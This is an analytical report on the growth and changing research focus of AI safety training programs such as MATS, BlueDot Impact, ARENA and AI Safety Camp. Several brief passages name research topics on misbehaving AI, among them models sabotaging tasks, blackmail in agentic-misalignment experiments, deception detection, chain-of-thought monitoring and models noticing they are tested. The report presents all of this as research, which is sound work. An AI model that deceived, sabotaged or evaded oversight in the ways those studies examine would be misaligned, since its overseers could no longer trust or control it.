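Most of these figures come from MATS's own descriptions of its cohorts. The summer 2024 figure is approximate and comes from *Sunishchal Dev*, MATS's profile of a former fellow. MATS (2026) gave the winter 2026 numbers after that cohort had finished, but the summer 2026 numbers date from before the summer cohort began.

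Between summer 2022 and summer 2026, the summer cohort grew from 31 to 120. The steady yearly rate that would produce this is

(120 / 31)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.40,

or about 40% a year. But growth wasn't steady. The summer cohort nearly doubled in the first year and grew by half in the second, then by 9% and 22%. Anyone who started counting in winter would also get a much less impressive result, since the winter cohort went from 58 to 87 in three years, or about 14% a year.

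MATS had 118 places in 2023, about 153 in 2024 and about 178 in 2025, counting all cohorts in each year to avoid having to choose a season. The first two cohorts of 2026 had 207 places, so growth since 2023 was about 21% a year. That excludes the autumn 2026 cohort, the first time MATS ran a third cohort in a year. If it was as large as the winter cohort, the growth rate would be about 36% a year. So by 2026 the number of cohorts mattered at least as much to MATS's growth as their size.

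### Were mentors the limit?

In 2022, MATS's organisers said that mentors' time limited how many people they could take. Between 2022 and 2026, the number of mentors in the summer cohort rose from 7 to a planned 100, or about 94% a year, while the number of fellows per mentor fell from 4.4 to 1.2. At the 2022 ratio, 100 mentors could have supervised more than 440 fellows, so a general shortage of willing mentors can't explain why the 2026 cohort is no larger than 120 fellows.

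MATS reported that 87 people applied to be mentors for its winter 2024–25 cohort. Together they hoped to take 223 scholars, but the program expected to accept only 80. For summer 2025, MATS took on 57 of 115 prospective mentors.

MATS turned the other mentor applicants away because of both quality and limited capacity, and the published figures don't show how much each mattered. For winter 2024–25, a panel of 12 advisers rated the applicants. As a rule of thumb, MATS took everyone who scored at least 7 out of 10, and added some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It chose these cut-offs partly to get good mentors and partly to end up with 80 scholars. With more money, desks and research managers, it could have lowered the cut-off, but some of the extra mentors would presumably have been worse.

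In governance, by contrast, MATS described available mentors as "clearly a limiting constraint" in comments on its winter 2023–24 cohort, and said that funding was not holding back its plans for the summer. It had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. When it approached 25 for the following year's programs and asked them to spread the word, seven more came forward. MATS thought that fellowships at GovAI, ERA, RAND and elsewhere were already using most of the people who could supervise such work. It also suspected that some governance researchers didn't want to be associated with the alignment community in Berkeley. One critic replied that MATS chose its mentors and fellows, and so had more influence over the balance between fields than it admitted.

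The falling ratio may also exaggerate how much attention each fellow gets. MATS's minimum is an hour a week with each fellow, so a mentor had to spend about four and a half hours a week in summer 2022, but little more than an hour in summer 2026. This change made mentoring much easier to combine with a full-time job, which probably helped MATS recruit so many mentors, but it didn't necessarily give fellows more time with their mentors.

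Some mentors also share fellows. In MATS's "megastream", a large group of mentors from several organisations, each project has a primary mentor and may have co-mentors who attend when needed. If two people supervise the same two fellows, the average falls to one fellow per mentor, although each fellow might still depend mainly on one of them. However, when MATS reported how many scholars each mentor had in winter 2024–25, it counted two people who shared scholars as one mentor.

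The average number of fellows per mentor also doesn't show how many people a typical fellow shares a mentor with. Suppose one mentor has ten fellows and nine others have one each. The average is 1.9 fellows per mentor, but more than half of the fellows share their mentor with nine other people. One mentor in the winter 2023–24 cohort did have ten scholars. In summer 2024, the median scholar shared a mentor with one other person. In MATS's provisional figures for the next cohort, the median was two others, so by this measure mentoring became more crowded for a while even though the number of mentors grew.

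### More applicants for each place

Completed applications to MATS's summer program rose from 1,184 in 2024 to 2,210 in 2026, or about 37% a year, while places rose by about 15% a year. Applications per place therefore rose from about 13 to about 18. The comparison uses only summers because summer programs attract more applicants than winter ones. The application figures come from *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of MATS's unsigned analysis of its admissions data.

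Some of this increase may be due to the quicker first form introduced with central admissions in summer 2026. Applications rose by 71% between the winter and summer cohorts of 2026, and interest in AI safety research probably didn't grow that much in a few months.

The anonymous analyst concludes that applicants are slowly becoming less formally qualified, with a growing share whose highest degree is a bachelor's and a modestly shrinking share with doctorates. The analyst's own table contradicts this:

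| Cohort | Highest degree a bachelor's | Highest degree a master's | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 38% | 34% | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| Winter 2026 | 35% | 36% | 28% |
| Summer 2026 | 35% | 32% | 8% |

The bachelor's share fell and then levelled off. The doctoral share rose over the first four cohorts and then dropped sharply in summer 2026, probably because of an error or a change in the form. Including the few applicants without a degree, the first four rows add up to between 98% and 101%, but the summer 2026 row adds up to only 75%. The table excludes people with no recorded level, so about a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants seem to be missing. If all of them had doctorates, the doctoral share would be 33%, the highest of any cohort. The figures up to winter 2026 suggest that applicants were becoming more qualified,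 but the summer 2026 figure can't show whether that continued.

The analyst also describes the summer 2026 pool as about twice the size of the winter 2024–25 pool, but it was two and a half times as large. Neither mistake affects the application counts, and duplicates hardly affect them. *MATS fellow selection* reports no more than 24 repeated entries in any cohort and seven in summer 2026, which leaves 2,203 people in that pool.

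### From 168 course participants to 10,000

Reading-group courses grew much faster than fellowships, and from a higher starting point. AGI Safety Fundamentals tested its curriculum on ten people in early 2021 and accepted 168 that summer. In 2022 it made 342 offers, but participation may not have doubled, since some people decline a place or never attend.

Participants also vary in how much of a course they do. If people with an offer in 2022 attended as regularly as the 2021 participants, about 71% of them, or roughly 240, would have gone to at least three-quarters of the discussions. Organisers were compiling these figures while running a program, and EA Cambridge's review of the 2021 course gives two different numbers of applicants, 258 and 268, though the difference is too small to matter.

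BlueDot Impact took over the course later in 2022, and its published totals are harder to interpret. In one description of itself, BlueDot Impact says it has trained over 5,000 professionals since 2022 and raised $35 million. On the page for its technical course, it says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and raised $71 million. It dates neither pair of figures.

The lower total is probably older. The amount raised can only go up, and both it and the number of people roughly double from one description to the other, as they might if BlueDot had grown and updated only some of its website. Alternatively, "professionals" could exclude students, or the higher total could count enrolments. BlueDot strongly recommends taking its AGI strategy course before the technical one, and 5,000 people taking two courses each would produce 10,000 enrolments. But BlueDot refers to people in both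 places, and neither explanation accounts for the difference in funding.

The higher figure covers all of BlueDot's courses, which have included a five-day introduction and a course on pandemics, so not everyone in it studied AI safety for 30 hours. BlueDot also offers a two-hour course that people take alone, and doesn't say whether it counts them as trained. An average of more than 2,000 people a year is still many times the size of the 2022 course, but a typical participant may well have spent less time on AI safety than those who took the original seven-week version.

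### Did programs grow faster than the field?

The 2025 model that put the field's workforce in 2015 at about 50 people lists 68 active technical organisations with the equivalent of 620 full-time workers, and 45 non-technical ones with 489. A curve fitted to the technical figures from 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year. A 2022 model by the same person predicted 484 technical workers for 2025, so growth was faster than expected.

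The 21% estimate is probably still too low, because the model holds each organisation's staff constant and so leaves out growth from hiring at existing organisations. If the field had 30 people in 2015, which seems more likely, it would have needed to grow by about 35% a year to reach 620 in 2025.

The figure of 620 also has problems. Apart Research appears twice in the list, with 10 workers in one row and 40 in the other. Someone at CHAI estimated that CHAI had about 18 technical workers, but the list gives 10. The same person pointed out that the list omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety but don't call themselves AI safety researchers. Some errors raise the total and others lower it, but this person expected the omissions to outweigh the rest.

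MATS's summer cohort may therefore have grown slightly faster than the technical workforce, or at about the same rate. But the workforce is everyone employed at one time, while a cohort is only the people taking part in one round of a program. A program that trained 100 people every year would not be growing, yet it could add 100 people to the field each year if they all found work and stayed.

A technical workforce of 620 that had grown by 21% in the previous year would have gained about 110 people. MATS alone had about 178 places in 2025, more than the whole technical field's estimated net growth, and Astra, LASR Labs and the Anthropic Fellows Program had further places. However, not every fellow was looking for a technical job, and organisations also had to replace people who left.

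### One person, several programs

Adding up cohort sizes counts some people more than once. MATS's cohorts from summer 2022 to summer 2025 had about 480 places, but when MATS advertised its summer 2026 program, it gave its total as 446 fellows. The difference of 34 is most likely due to people who attended twice, although two of the cohort figures are approximate. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* gives a later total of 527. That is an increase of 81 after a winter cohort of 87, which would fit if about six of the winter fellows had attended before.

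The extension creates a similar risk of double counting, because everyone on it was already counted in the main program. A count of the people MATS was supporting in a given month should include them, but they aren't new entrants.

Overlap between different programs is harder to measure. Sunishchal Dev was a MATS fellow in 2024, then a teaching assistant at ARENA and a fellow at the research organisation RAND, so a total for all fellowships would count Dev twice. BlueDot Impact lists eight programs that its former participants later joined, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship, and advertises its technical course as preparation for them. Many people take several programs because the programs are meant to follow one another. There is no shared register for removing duplicates, so nobody knows how many different people the programs have reached.

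A single program's size also depends on who is counted. AI Safety Camp accepted 25 people in 2018, and 21 came. ML Safety Scholars began with about 104 students and ended with 63 graduates. MATS's figure of 60 scholars for summer 2023 covers the research phase, which followed a month of online training. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on an academic mailing list, announces five weeks of online research training for about 32 people, only some of whom will then join MATS. The others win a competitive place and do the training but aren't counted among the 120 fellows, so whether they took part in an entry program depends on the definition.

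Counting participants at different stages can produce discrepancies that are hard to explain later. MATS surveyed people from its first four programs, and the 72 who replied were 46% of the total, which implies a total of 155 to 158 people. If the 2021 trial had five participants, as Kidd recalled, the four programs had 154 places, and the number of people should have been lower still because some attended more than once. Perhaps the trial was larger than Kidd remembered, or perhaps MATS also surveyed some people who had only done the online training.

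Missing records distort the growth rate as well as the totals. MATS describes each of its past cohorts on its website, but the table has no figures for the sizes of MIRI's 2017 and 2019 summer programs. Gaps in the early years make growth look too fast because the starting total is too low, while gaps in recent years, such as those for ARENA and SPAR, make it look too slow. More participants are probably missing from recent years because more programs were running, but each one missing from 2017 affects the growth rate more because the known total for that year is so small.

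## How did program content follow the field's research agendas?

The 14 people at MIRI's 2016 summer program studied logic, decision theory and their own habits of reasoning. Ten years later, a newcomer might build a cybersecurity benchmark, look for signs of deception inside a language model, or study how governments could regulate companies that make DNA to order. Mentor lists, syllabuses, tracks and project lists from the years in between suggest roughly this order:

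| Years | Subjects that grew | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Agent foundations and rationality | The timetables of MIRI and CFAR's programs |
| 2022 | Machine-learning engineering | MLAB's exercises; ML Safety Scholars |
| 2022–2024 | Mechanistic interpretability | REMIX; MATS's mentors in winter 2023–24 |
| 2023–2025 | Evaluations and governance | MATS's plans for summer 2024; mentors at Pivotal |
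| 2025–2026 | Security, oversight of AI agents, biosecurity and founding organisations | MATS's tracks; SPAR's projects; new incubators |

The order roughly shows which subjects were growing, but older subjects usually continued alongside new ones, and some programs don't fit it. FHI had scholars working on biosecurity by 2020. CHAI's interns worked on robustness and on learning what people want, neither of which is in the table. At MATS, evaluations had more mentors than mechanistic interpretability in winter 2022–23, so the two subjects arrived there in the opposite order.

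*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events since 2005, gives a similar picture of the field's research. Foundations and strategy account for 67% of events up to 2013 but only 6% from 2024 to mid-2026, when technical safety reached about 60%. However, the first figure is based on only nine events, and the dataset's compiler recorded recent years in much more detail. Paper counts are firmer evidence. A search for work on mechanistic interpretability found about 34 preprints from 2020 and 657 from 2025.

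Programs in the dataset also became quicker to pick up new subjects. The delay fell from more than two years to about one year or less, probably because there were hardly any programs before 2021 that could have taken up a new technical subject. An influential series of articles on mechanistic interpretability began in March 2020, and newcomers could study the subject at REMIX and MATS by the winter of 2022–23. Beth Barnes started an evaluations group at ARC in 2022 and was on MATS's list of mentors that autumn. By 2023, Redwood had a formal agenda for AI control, which aims to keep an AI from doing harm even if it is misaligned. MATS planned to expand work on control in summer 2024.

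### MATS's mentors, sorted by subject

MATS is the best program to compare more closely because it published its mentors' names. The table sorts the mentors by the main subject of their research at the time. The names for winter 2022–23 come from *SERI MATS Program*, the call for applications, and those for winter 2023–24 come from MATS's review of that cohort. The last column covers the seven streams that MATS describes on its summer 2026 page.

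| Main subject | Winter 2022–23 | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2026 streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations and other theory of goals, values and cooperation | 8: Armstrong, Clifton, Critch, Gorman, Hebbar, Kosoy, Soares, Wentworth | 4: Clifton, Dalrymple, Kosoy, Oesterheld | Abram Demski |
| Interpretability | 1: Nanda | 8: Garriga-Alonso, Hoogland, Jenner, Murfet, Nanda, Rumbelow, Sharkey, Turner | Neel Nanda; Arthur Conmy; ARC |
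| How models behave, and how to test, train or control them | 7: Barnes, Evans, Hendrycks, Hubinger, Krakovna, Pope, Turner | 11: Casper, Cooper Stickland, Feng, Hubinger, Ladish, Lindner, Michael, Rein, Scheurer, Ward, Zou | AI control; cybersecurity benchmarks; the megastream |
| Strategy and governance | 1: Ngo | 0 | None of the seven |

In one year, the share of mentors working on theory fell from nearly half to about a sixth, while the number working on interpretability rose from one to eight. Only five of the 17 mentors from the first winter appear in the second list: Clifton, Hubinger, Kosoy, Nanda and Turner. Most of the change therefore came from new mentors, though Turner also moved from studying how training shapes a model's goals to studying models' internals.

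Some of these classifications are debatable. Clifton and Oesterheld studied cooperation between AI systems, Armstrong and Gorman studied how to extend human values to unfamiliar situations, and Dalrymple worked on mathematical guarantees of safety. A stricter definition of agent foundations would exclude these five researchers, but the number of mentors in that category would still fall from five to one. Casper and Zou did some work on models' internals, and counting them under interpretability would raise its total to ten.

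The first list is also preliminary, while the second is final. MATS published the first before the program began, and Ngo later decided not to take scholars beyond the training stage. For the second, MATS gives the number of mentors as 20 in one place but names 23 in another. Counting the four from one New York University research group as a single mentor would explain the difference.

Seven streams are too few to reliably estimate each topic's share of a summer program with 100 planned mentors, particularly since the megastream alone draws on dozens of researchers. But they include work missing from the first two lists. One stream builds benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity. Another studies how to stop an AI from tampering with training data, and whether people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

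### MATS decides it has too much interpretability

At the end of winter 2023–24, MATS scholars presented their research over two days, and the whole first day was on interpretability. Interpretability featured in 52% of talks, and mechanistic interpretability in 37%. MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and decided to reduce its share in the next program and increase the shares of evaluations, scalable oversight and control. It also decided to look for governance mentors, having concentrated on technical research until then.

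MATS still worried, as Kidd had in 2022, that its choice of mentors could steer the field. It had about 60 scholars when it estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers. MATS planned an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose mentors, which would also make MATS answerable to people other than its executives.

In comments on the review, MATS gave figures for the research its scholars had done and for what it intended next:

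| Subject | Winter 2023–24 | Planned for summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 17% |

Oversight and control would gain ten percentage points, about as much as interpretability would lose. Evaluations would stay about the same, although MATS had said it would increase them too. Interpretability would still be the largest subject because it remained the most popular among both applicants and potential mentors.

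In its review, MATS expected to have at least two mentors in technical governance, which covers technical questions that rules on AI depend on. Within days of publishing the review, it had four governance mentors, but they made up only about a tenth of the summer's mentors. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge planned for two-thirds of its fellows to work on governance or technical governance. MATS probably could not have matched that share quickly, because few governance researchers had agreed to mentor there.

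### The same mentor with a different subject

Neel Nanda appears under the same heading in all three columns of the mentor table, but his fellows' work changed a great deal. In winter 2023–24, his trainees read papers on how the parts of a language model work together, including Redwood's study of how GPT-2 chooses a name to complete a sentence. They watched him do research, programmed in pairs and discussed whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. They then spent two weeks on research sprints.

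In December 2025, Nanda, Arthur Conmy, Lewis Smith and five colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had changed strategy over the previous year. They had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Instead, they chose problems that seemed likely to matter for making AGI safe and measured whether their methods helped.

Nanda's stream for summer 2026 follows this approach. A fellow might use interpretability to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested, or to find out why it did something worrying. Fellows should read the chain of thought instead of examining the network if that works better. In 2023, some of this work would have counted as evaluations or oversight. Comparing the proportions of work labelled "interpretability" therefore understates how much MATS's research changed between the two dates.

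MATS's general teaching changed too. For winter 2022–23, it planned workshops on rationality and building models of the world, similar to what CFAR had taught at MIRI's summer programs. A year later, the workshops outside its formal assignments covered preparing for a conference, making research ideas concrete, explaining how a project would reduce risk, avoiding burnout, and running evaluations of language models. MATS still explicitly aimed to improve scholars' judgement, but it now relied mainly on mentors and research plans to do so.

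Strategy took up more of the syllabus as well. AGI Safety Fundamentals spent three of its seven weeks in early 2022 on technical remedies and one on governance. MATS's seven weekly discussions in winter 2023–24 covered these questions:

1. How will AGI arise?
2. Is the world vulnerable to AI?
3. How hard is alignment?
4. Which safety research should come first?
5. What are AI companies doing?
6. Which governance measures would reduce the risk?
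7. What would a good future look like?

MATS could leave technical methods to mentors, so the two syllabuses served different purposes. Still, there was little demand for the new one. The median scholar attended four of the seven discussions, and more than half wanted fewer. One scholar found them basic for anyone who already read LessWrong. The organisers were evidently more interested in strategy and governance than the scholars they had selected.

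### From "Alignment Theory" to seven tracks

MATS stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" in 2022 and "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" by early 2024. The ampersand marked theory as only one part of the program, which suited a cohort where theorists were a minority of the mentors. In its 2026 announcements, the organisation calls itself MATS Research and describes its field as "AI alignment and security research".

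Security also became more prominent in other names around the same time. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute later supplied mentors to MATS.

MATS now has seven tracks:

- Empirical research, by far the broadest, which covers most experiments on models.
- Theory.
- Strategy and forecasting.
- Policy and governance.
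- Systems security.
- Founding and field-building.
- Biosecurity.

The last two started in autumn 2026, according to MATS's announcement of that cohort, so the summer program presumably had five. For its policy work, MATS particularly wanted people with backgrounds in national security, cybersecurity, US-China relations, biosecurity or nuclear policy. MATS had listed none of these in its 2022 call, when it asked for research experience in subjects such as machine learning, mathematics, physics or neuroscience.

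The website gives the seven tracks equal prominence, but the list doesn't show how many fellows are in each. Two tracks are new and one covers most of the field's experiments, so biosecurity doesn't necessarily have a seventh of the fellows.

### Projects in other programs

In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* compared the work offered by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg, who had read many project descriptions while applying for AI safety research posts, wanted to see which themes the field was recruiting new researchers to work on. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the programs' public lists and labelled each with one or more research themes.

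This is a sensible way to compare programs that describe themselves differently, but it measures what mentors offer, which can differ from what participants do. A MATS stream may take ten full-time fellows, while an AI Safety Camp project may have a handful of people working ten hours a week. Counting each as one entry will overstate the share of research time spent on the camp's subjects. Including projects that mentors offer but can't fill will also overstate the time spent on those projects' subjects.

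Projects with several labels are also hard to count. One of the 137 projects on SPAR's spring 2026 list would build a "neural circuit breaker", which monitors a model's internal activity for signs of deception or power-seeking and halts the model before it acts. SPAR labels it as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Counting it once under each label gives it three times the weight of a project with a single label. Counting it as a third of a project under each label avoids that but understates interpretability, which the whole project depends on.

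SPAR's list also includes a project on DNA screening that looks at how regulation has worked in other industries. Pivotal's mentors offer projects on tests of AI's biological capabilities, legal tests of AI safety and tests of control methods. Evaluations have therefore become a method in many subjects as well as a subject of their own.

Programs for founders are newer. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), a guide to alternatives for rejected applicants, lists incubators run by Constellation, BlueDot Impact and Catalyze Impact, among others. Larkin describes two more programs from late 2026: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and an intensive program in Washington for technical people moving into policy. Both came out of another entry program, the Generator Residency.

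The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship has changed more in its results than in its aims. In its first summer, 2022, PIBBSS brought in people from brain science, ecology, statistical mechanics, law, economics, philosophy of science and other fields, hoping that their knowledge of natural and social systems would help with alignment. In its review of the third summer, 2024, PIBBSS still described the fellowship as interdisciplinary but singled out advances in mechanistic interpretability among the results.

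### Why did the emphasis shift?

Programs gradually moved from theory to experiments mostly because AI models improved, while the mix of topics in any one cohort depended mostly on which mentors were available. Funders and employers seem mainly to have strengthened trends that were already under way.

MIRI taught theory in 2015 partly because there was no advanced AI to test ideas on. By 2026 a fellow could study whether one model detects another sabotaging a task, which requires models capable of attempting the sabotage. Likewise, nobody could study how reliable a chain of thought is until models produced one worth reading. But the three-year gap between GPT-2 and REMIX suggests that a suitable model isn't enough to start a program. The availability of models also doesn't explain why founding organisations became a track in 2026 and not in 2022.

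The effect of mentor supply is easiest to see in winter 2023–24. When MATS called for applications that October, it named 17 mentors, five of whom worked mainly on interpretability. The final list dropped Owain Evans, Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris and added nine others, three of them in interpretability, which raised the subject's share of mentors from 29% to 35%. Constellation was starting its Astra Fellowship and a visiting researcher program that winter. Some of MATS's mentors said they would otherwise have mentored elsewhere, so the programs were competing for some of the same people.

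MATS also gave extra places to the mentors it thought would use them best, so an experienced mentor might get a fourth scholar before a new mentor got a first. Nanda had ten scholars. Allocating places this way makes sense if good supervision is rare, but it also favours the topics experienced mentors already work on.

The evidence on whether funders shaped program content is mixed. *A genealogy of AI safety* found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, and estimated that the topic received about 37 times the research attention this sum would predict. If grants determined subjects, MATS should have had very few interpretability mentors. But the $1 million surely excludes most interpretability funding, because companies pay their own interpretability researchers and a grant to MATS counts as field-building even if half of its scholars study interpretability.

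A funding explanation fits governance better. In the same dataset, governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, just before MATS began seriously seeking governance mentors. However, MATS's governance plans were limited by a shortage of mentors, not money. Funding could have helped indirectly by creating jobs for people who later became mentors, but that takes years.

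Funders probably had more influence through their opinion of particular mentors. MATS said that the number of scholars it could afford depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about its chosen mentors. This gives a program a reason to pick mentors its funders already admire, even if nobody tells it to. One PIBBSS donor thought that the main funders of technical safety had turned towards applied research, and supported the program partly to keep more speculative work going (*Why I funded PIBBSS*). The donor's main reservation was that PIBBSS might be moving towards mainstream interpretability, which could make it easier to fund.

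Programs don't always follow their funders' stated preferences. In a list of technical research it wanted to support, Open Philanthropy asked for work on inputs that accidentally make models misbehave. It was less interested in deliberate attacks, and described this as preferring safety to security. MATS still created a systems security track while getting most of its money from Open Philanthropy. The preference applied to only one area of research, but the example suggests that MATS did not simply copy its funder's list.

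Employers gave scholars reasons to choose certain subjects. The 2022 call listed MIRI and several other small groups interested in theory among the possible employers. When MATS asked 23 scholars in early 2024 which organisations they wanted at its career fair, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nanda pointed out that this preference was reasonable for people who wanted to continue in interpretability, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind had strong teams. A critic replied that people might also be choosing interpretability because they wanted to work at those companies.

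The need to publish also favors experiments on language models. At the end of that winter, more than 60% of scholars said their publication record was an obstacle to a career in AI safety, the most common answer. An experiment on a language model can become a conference paper within a few months, whereas a new idea in agent foundations may take much longer and has fewer venues. A newcomer who needs a job soon would have good reason to prefer the experiment, whatever they thought of the two agendas.

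### What stayed

Agent foundations lost most of its share but did not disappear. Vanessa Kosoy mentored in both winters in the table. In summer 2026, Abram Demski offered a stream on when people can justifiably trust an AI system, a question close to MIRI's old one about whether an AI can trust its successor.

Other theorists now study real neural networks. ARC's summer 2026 stream sought people with a strong mathematical background to work on explaining what networks do, starting from theory. The subject is interpretability, but the methods resemble MIRI's more than Nanda's. Fellows work in ARC's offices and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

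Newcomers interested in mathematical alignment research can also apply to Iliad, an organisation devoted to it. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* places the Iliad Fellowship in its most advanced stage, alongside MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, though it describes its placements as partly based on impressions. Having a separate fellowship makes the subject less dependent on how many theorists a large general program admits.

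MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, and the fellowship it announced in 2025 was in technical governance. So anyone who wanted to learn agent foundations in 2026 had to look mainly outside MIRI, the organisation that had first taught it.

### Did programs follow agendas or set them?

Participants mostly began with questions that established researchers had already chosen. In the first week of the megastream, for example, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at a session that Anthropic runs. Fellows may also pitch ideas. They spend about a week trying out the options, and the person who proposed a project normally becomes its main mentor. In winter 2023–24, about three-quarters of MATS's mentors said they would otherwise have spent their time with scholars on their existing projects.

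Some of the results then changed what other people worked on. One mentor credited MATS's winter 2022–23 cohort with "the whole line of steering vectors", though the mentor was judging their own stream's work and may overstate its role. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, for example towards more honest answers. The SPAR project on a neural circuit breaker also builds on another program's work. It takes its list of dangerous behaviours from Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment, which included the fellows' blackmail experiment.

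Former participants have had a larger effect by setting up organisations. By October 2023, MATS alumni had founded Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, and Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to AI safety. That theory uses geometry to study why a network settles on one solution when many others fit its training data equally well. It was hardly an established alignment agenda when MATS began in 2021. In 2023, Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland mentored at MATS with Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct Timaeus's research, and MATS now offers newcomers a stream with both of them (*Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*).

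## Which programs ended or changed form, and why?

Several of the first programs to teach these subjects no longer exist, and at least one surviving program nearly closed. The reasons vary, and some are better supported by evidence than others.

| Cause | Case | What happened | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host changed direction | MIRI's summer program and AIRCS | No summer program after 2019, no AIRCS workshop after early 2020 | Inference from dates |
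| The host closed | FHI's Research Scholars Programme | Hiring stopped in 2020; FHI closed in April 2024 | Sandberg's account, from inside FHI |
| Funders didn't want the product | RAISE | Closed in 2019 | Its founder's account |
| The host stopped, but others used its material | MLAB | No run by Redwood after 2022 | Inference from Redwood's hiring |
| A major funder collapsed | AI Safety Camp | Nearly closed in 2024 | The organisers' account, which some grantmakers dispute |

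### Did the pandemic end MIRI's workshops?

AIRCS workshops put a group of strangers in one house for four days, which COVID-19 made impossible. MIRI held its last workshops just before the pandemic, and a sixth summer program would have fallen in the first summer of lockdowns.

The pandemic doesn't explain why neither program came back, since Redwood taught 28 people in person in Berkeley in January 2022 and MATS brought its first full cohort there that summer. In 2023 MIRI wrote, without giving a reason, that it wasn't actively planning any AIRCS workshops but might run more in the future.

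A change in MIRI's research is the more likely reason the AIRCS workshops ended. MIRI had started AIRCS when it needed engineers for new research directions it had begun in 2017. In December 2020 it reported limited progress on those directions and said its research leaders were looking for more promising approaches. MIRI would then have had little use for a workshop every six weeks to find engineers. Its turn to communications and policy in 2024 came too late to have stopped the workshops, though it makes a revival less likely.

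The same reasoning is weaker for the summer program, which taught theory. MIRI might still have wanted people with that training, and CFAR, which ran the program, may have had its own reasons.

### FHI's programme ended before FHI did

FHI's Research Scholars Programme stopped taking people around 2020, when Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring. Even someone who started a two-year contract just before the freeze would normally have finished in 2022, about two years before FHI closed in April 2024.

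FHI's program is the clearest example of one whose end had little to do with popularity or funding. Some of FHI's training work continued elsewhere. GovAI began as a research group at FHI, became independent in 2021, and still runs fellowships.

### A course that funders didn't want

RAISE, an online course in alignment, closed in 2019. Its founder said it had failed to make something funders wanted to pay for. It also had to write its lessons before anyone could tell whether they were good.

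The success of AGI Safety Fundamentals two years later suggests that people did want a course. It doesn't suggest that RAISE could have succeeded by using a reading list, because the field was smaller in 2019 and lockdowns may have helped AGI Safety Fundamentals. The funders might give a different explanation. Still, founders of failed projects have good reason to blame bad luck, so one who blames the product is fairly believable.

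### How MLAB outlived its host

Redwood ran its bootcamp twice, in January and August 2022. It gave no public reason for stopping, but it probably had little need for a third run, because an employer with at most about 15 researchers can't keep hiring from a bootcamp of 40 people.

Other people could continue without Redwood because MLAB consisted mostly of written exercises. Rio P announced a version in Oxford for just under ten participants and two or three teaching assistants, from September 23 to October 7. The organisers paid for housing and for travel within Britain, but not from abroad. They cut the course from three weeks to two:

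| Days | Oxford exercises |
|---|---|
| 1 | A raytracer, to practise PyTorch |
| 2 | A ResNet, a type of network that recognises images |
| 3 | A program for backpropagation, which works out how each weight affects a network's error |
| 4 | Training a model and choosing its settings |
| 5 | A small GPT, and ways of generating text from it |
| 6–8 | Interpretability of transformers, the kind of network behind GPT |
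| 9–10 | Reinforcement learning |

Three of the ten days covered interpretability. The first MLAB had mostly taught participants to build and train models, so the shorter course was also more directly about safety research.

ARENA, in London, turned the same material into a regular program. It kept the in-person format, the free places and the focus on learning by building. Its published exercises still include the raytracer and a transformer that participants write themselves, and it later added a section on evaluating language models. It also made the course longer, with the ninth run lasting five weeks, from October 5 to November 6, 2026, according to Larkin's calendar. Unlike the Oxford organisers, ARENA also pays for travel from abroad.

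The larger change is in who the bootcamp serves. Redwood taught engineers partly so that it could hire some of them, whereas ARENA prepares people for fellowships and jobs at other organisations. ARENA can keep running as long as organisations in the field need engineers and someone else will pay for the training.

### AI Safety Camp runs out of money

After FTX went bankrupt, AI Safety Camp set aside $255,000 in case it had to return money that came from the exchange. In June 2023 it froze a year's salary for three staff, and its operations coordinator had to leave. Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors ran the next camp, the ninth, as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, but could spend it only on stipends for participants.

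That December they asked for money to run a tenth camp. The cheapest version would cost $58,000, nearly all of it to pay two organisers for four months. A fuller version would cost $313,000 and include a third organiser, more support for the teams and $185,000 in stipends.

Six weeks later, AI Safety Camp's organisers had very little of this money. On January 24, 2024, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) reported in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they had one private gift of €5,000 and offers of $7,000 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. The $7,000 would go back to the donors unless the Manifund total reached $28,000. With that amount, the organisers might be able to help project leads get started over two and a half months, after which the leads would continue on their own. The organisers couldn't work unpaid again because they had no savings left. They also warned that a program is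 hard to restart once its organisers have moved on, so a pause would probably end the camp.

Meanwhile, the ninth camp was under way, with 26 projects on subjects from agent foundations to copyright lawsuits. Its organisers needed $28,000 to attempt another camp. Linsefors guessed that MATS spent about $50,000 per fellow.

### The case for a cheap program

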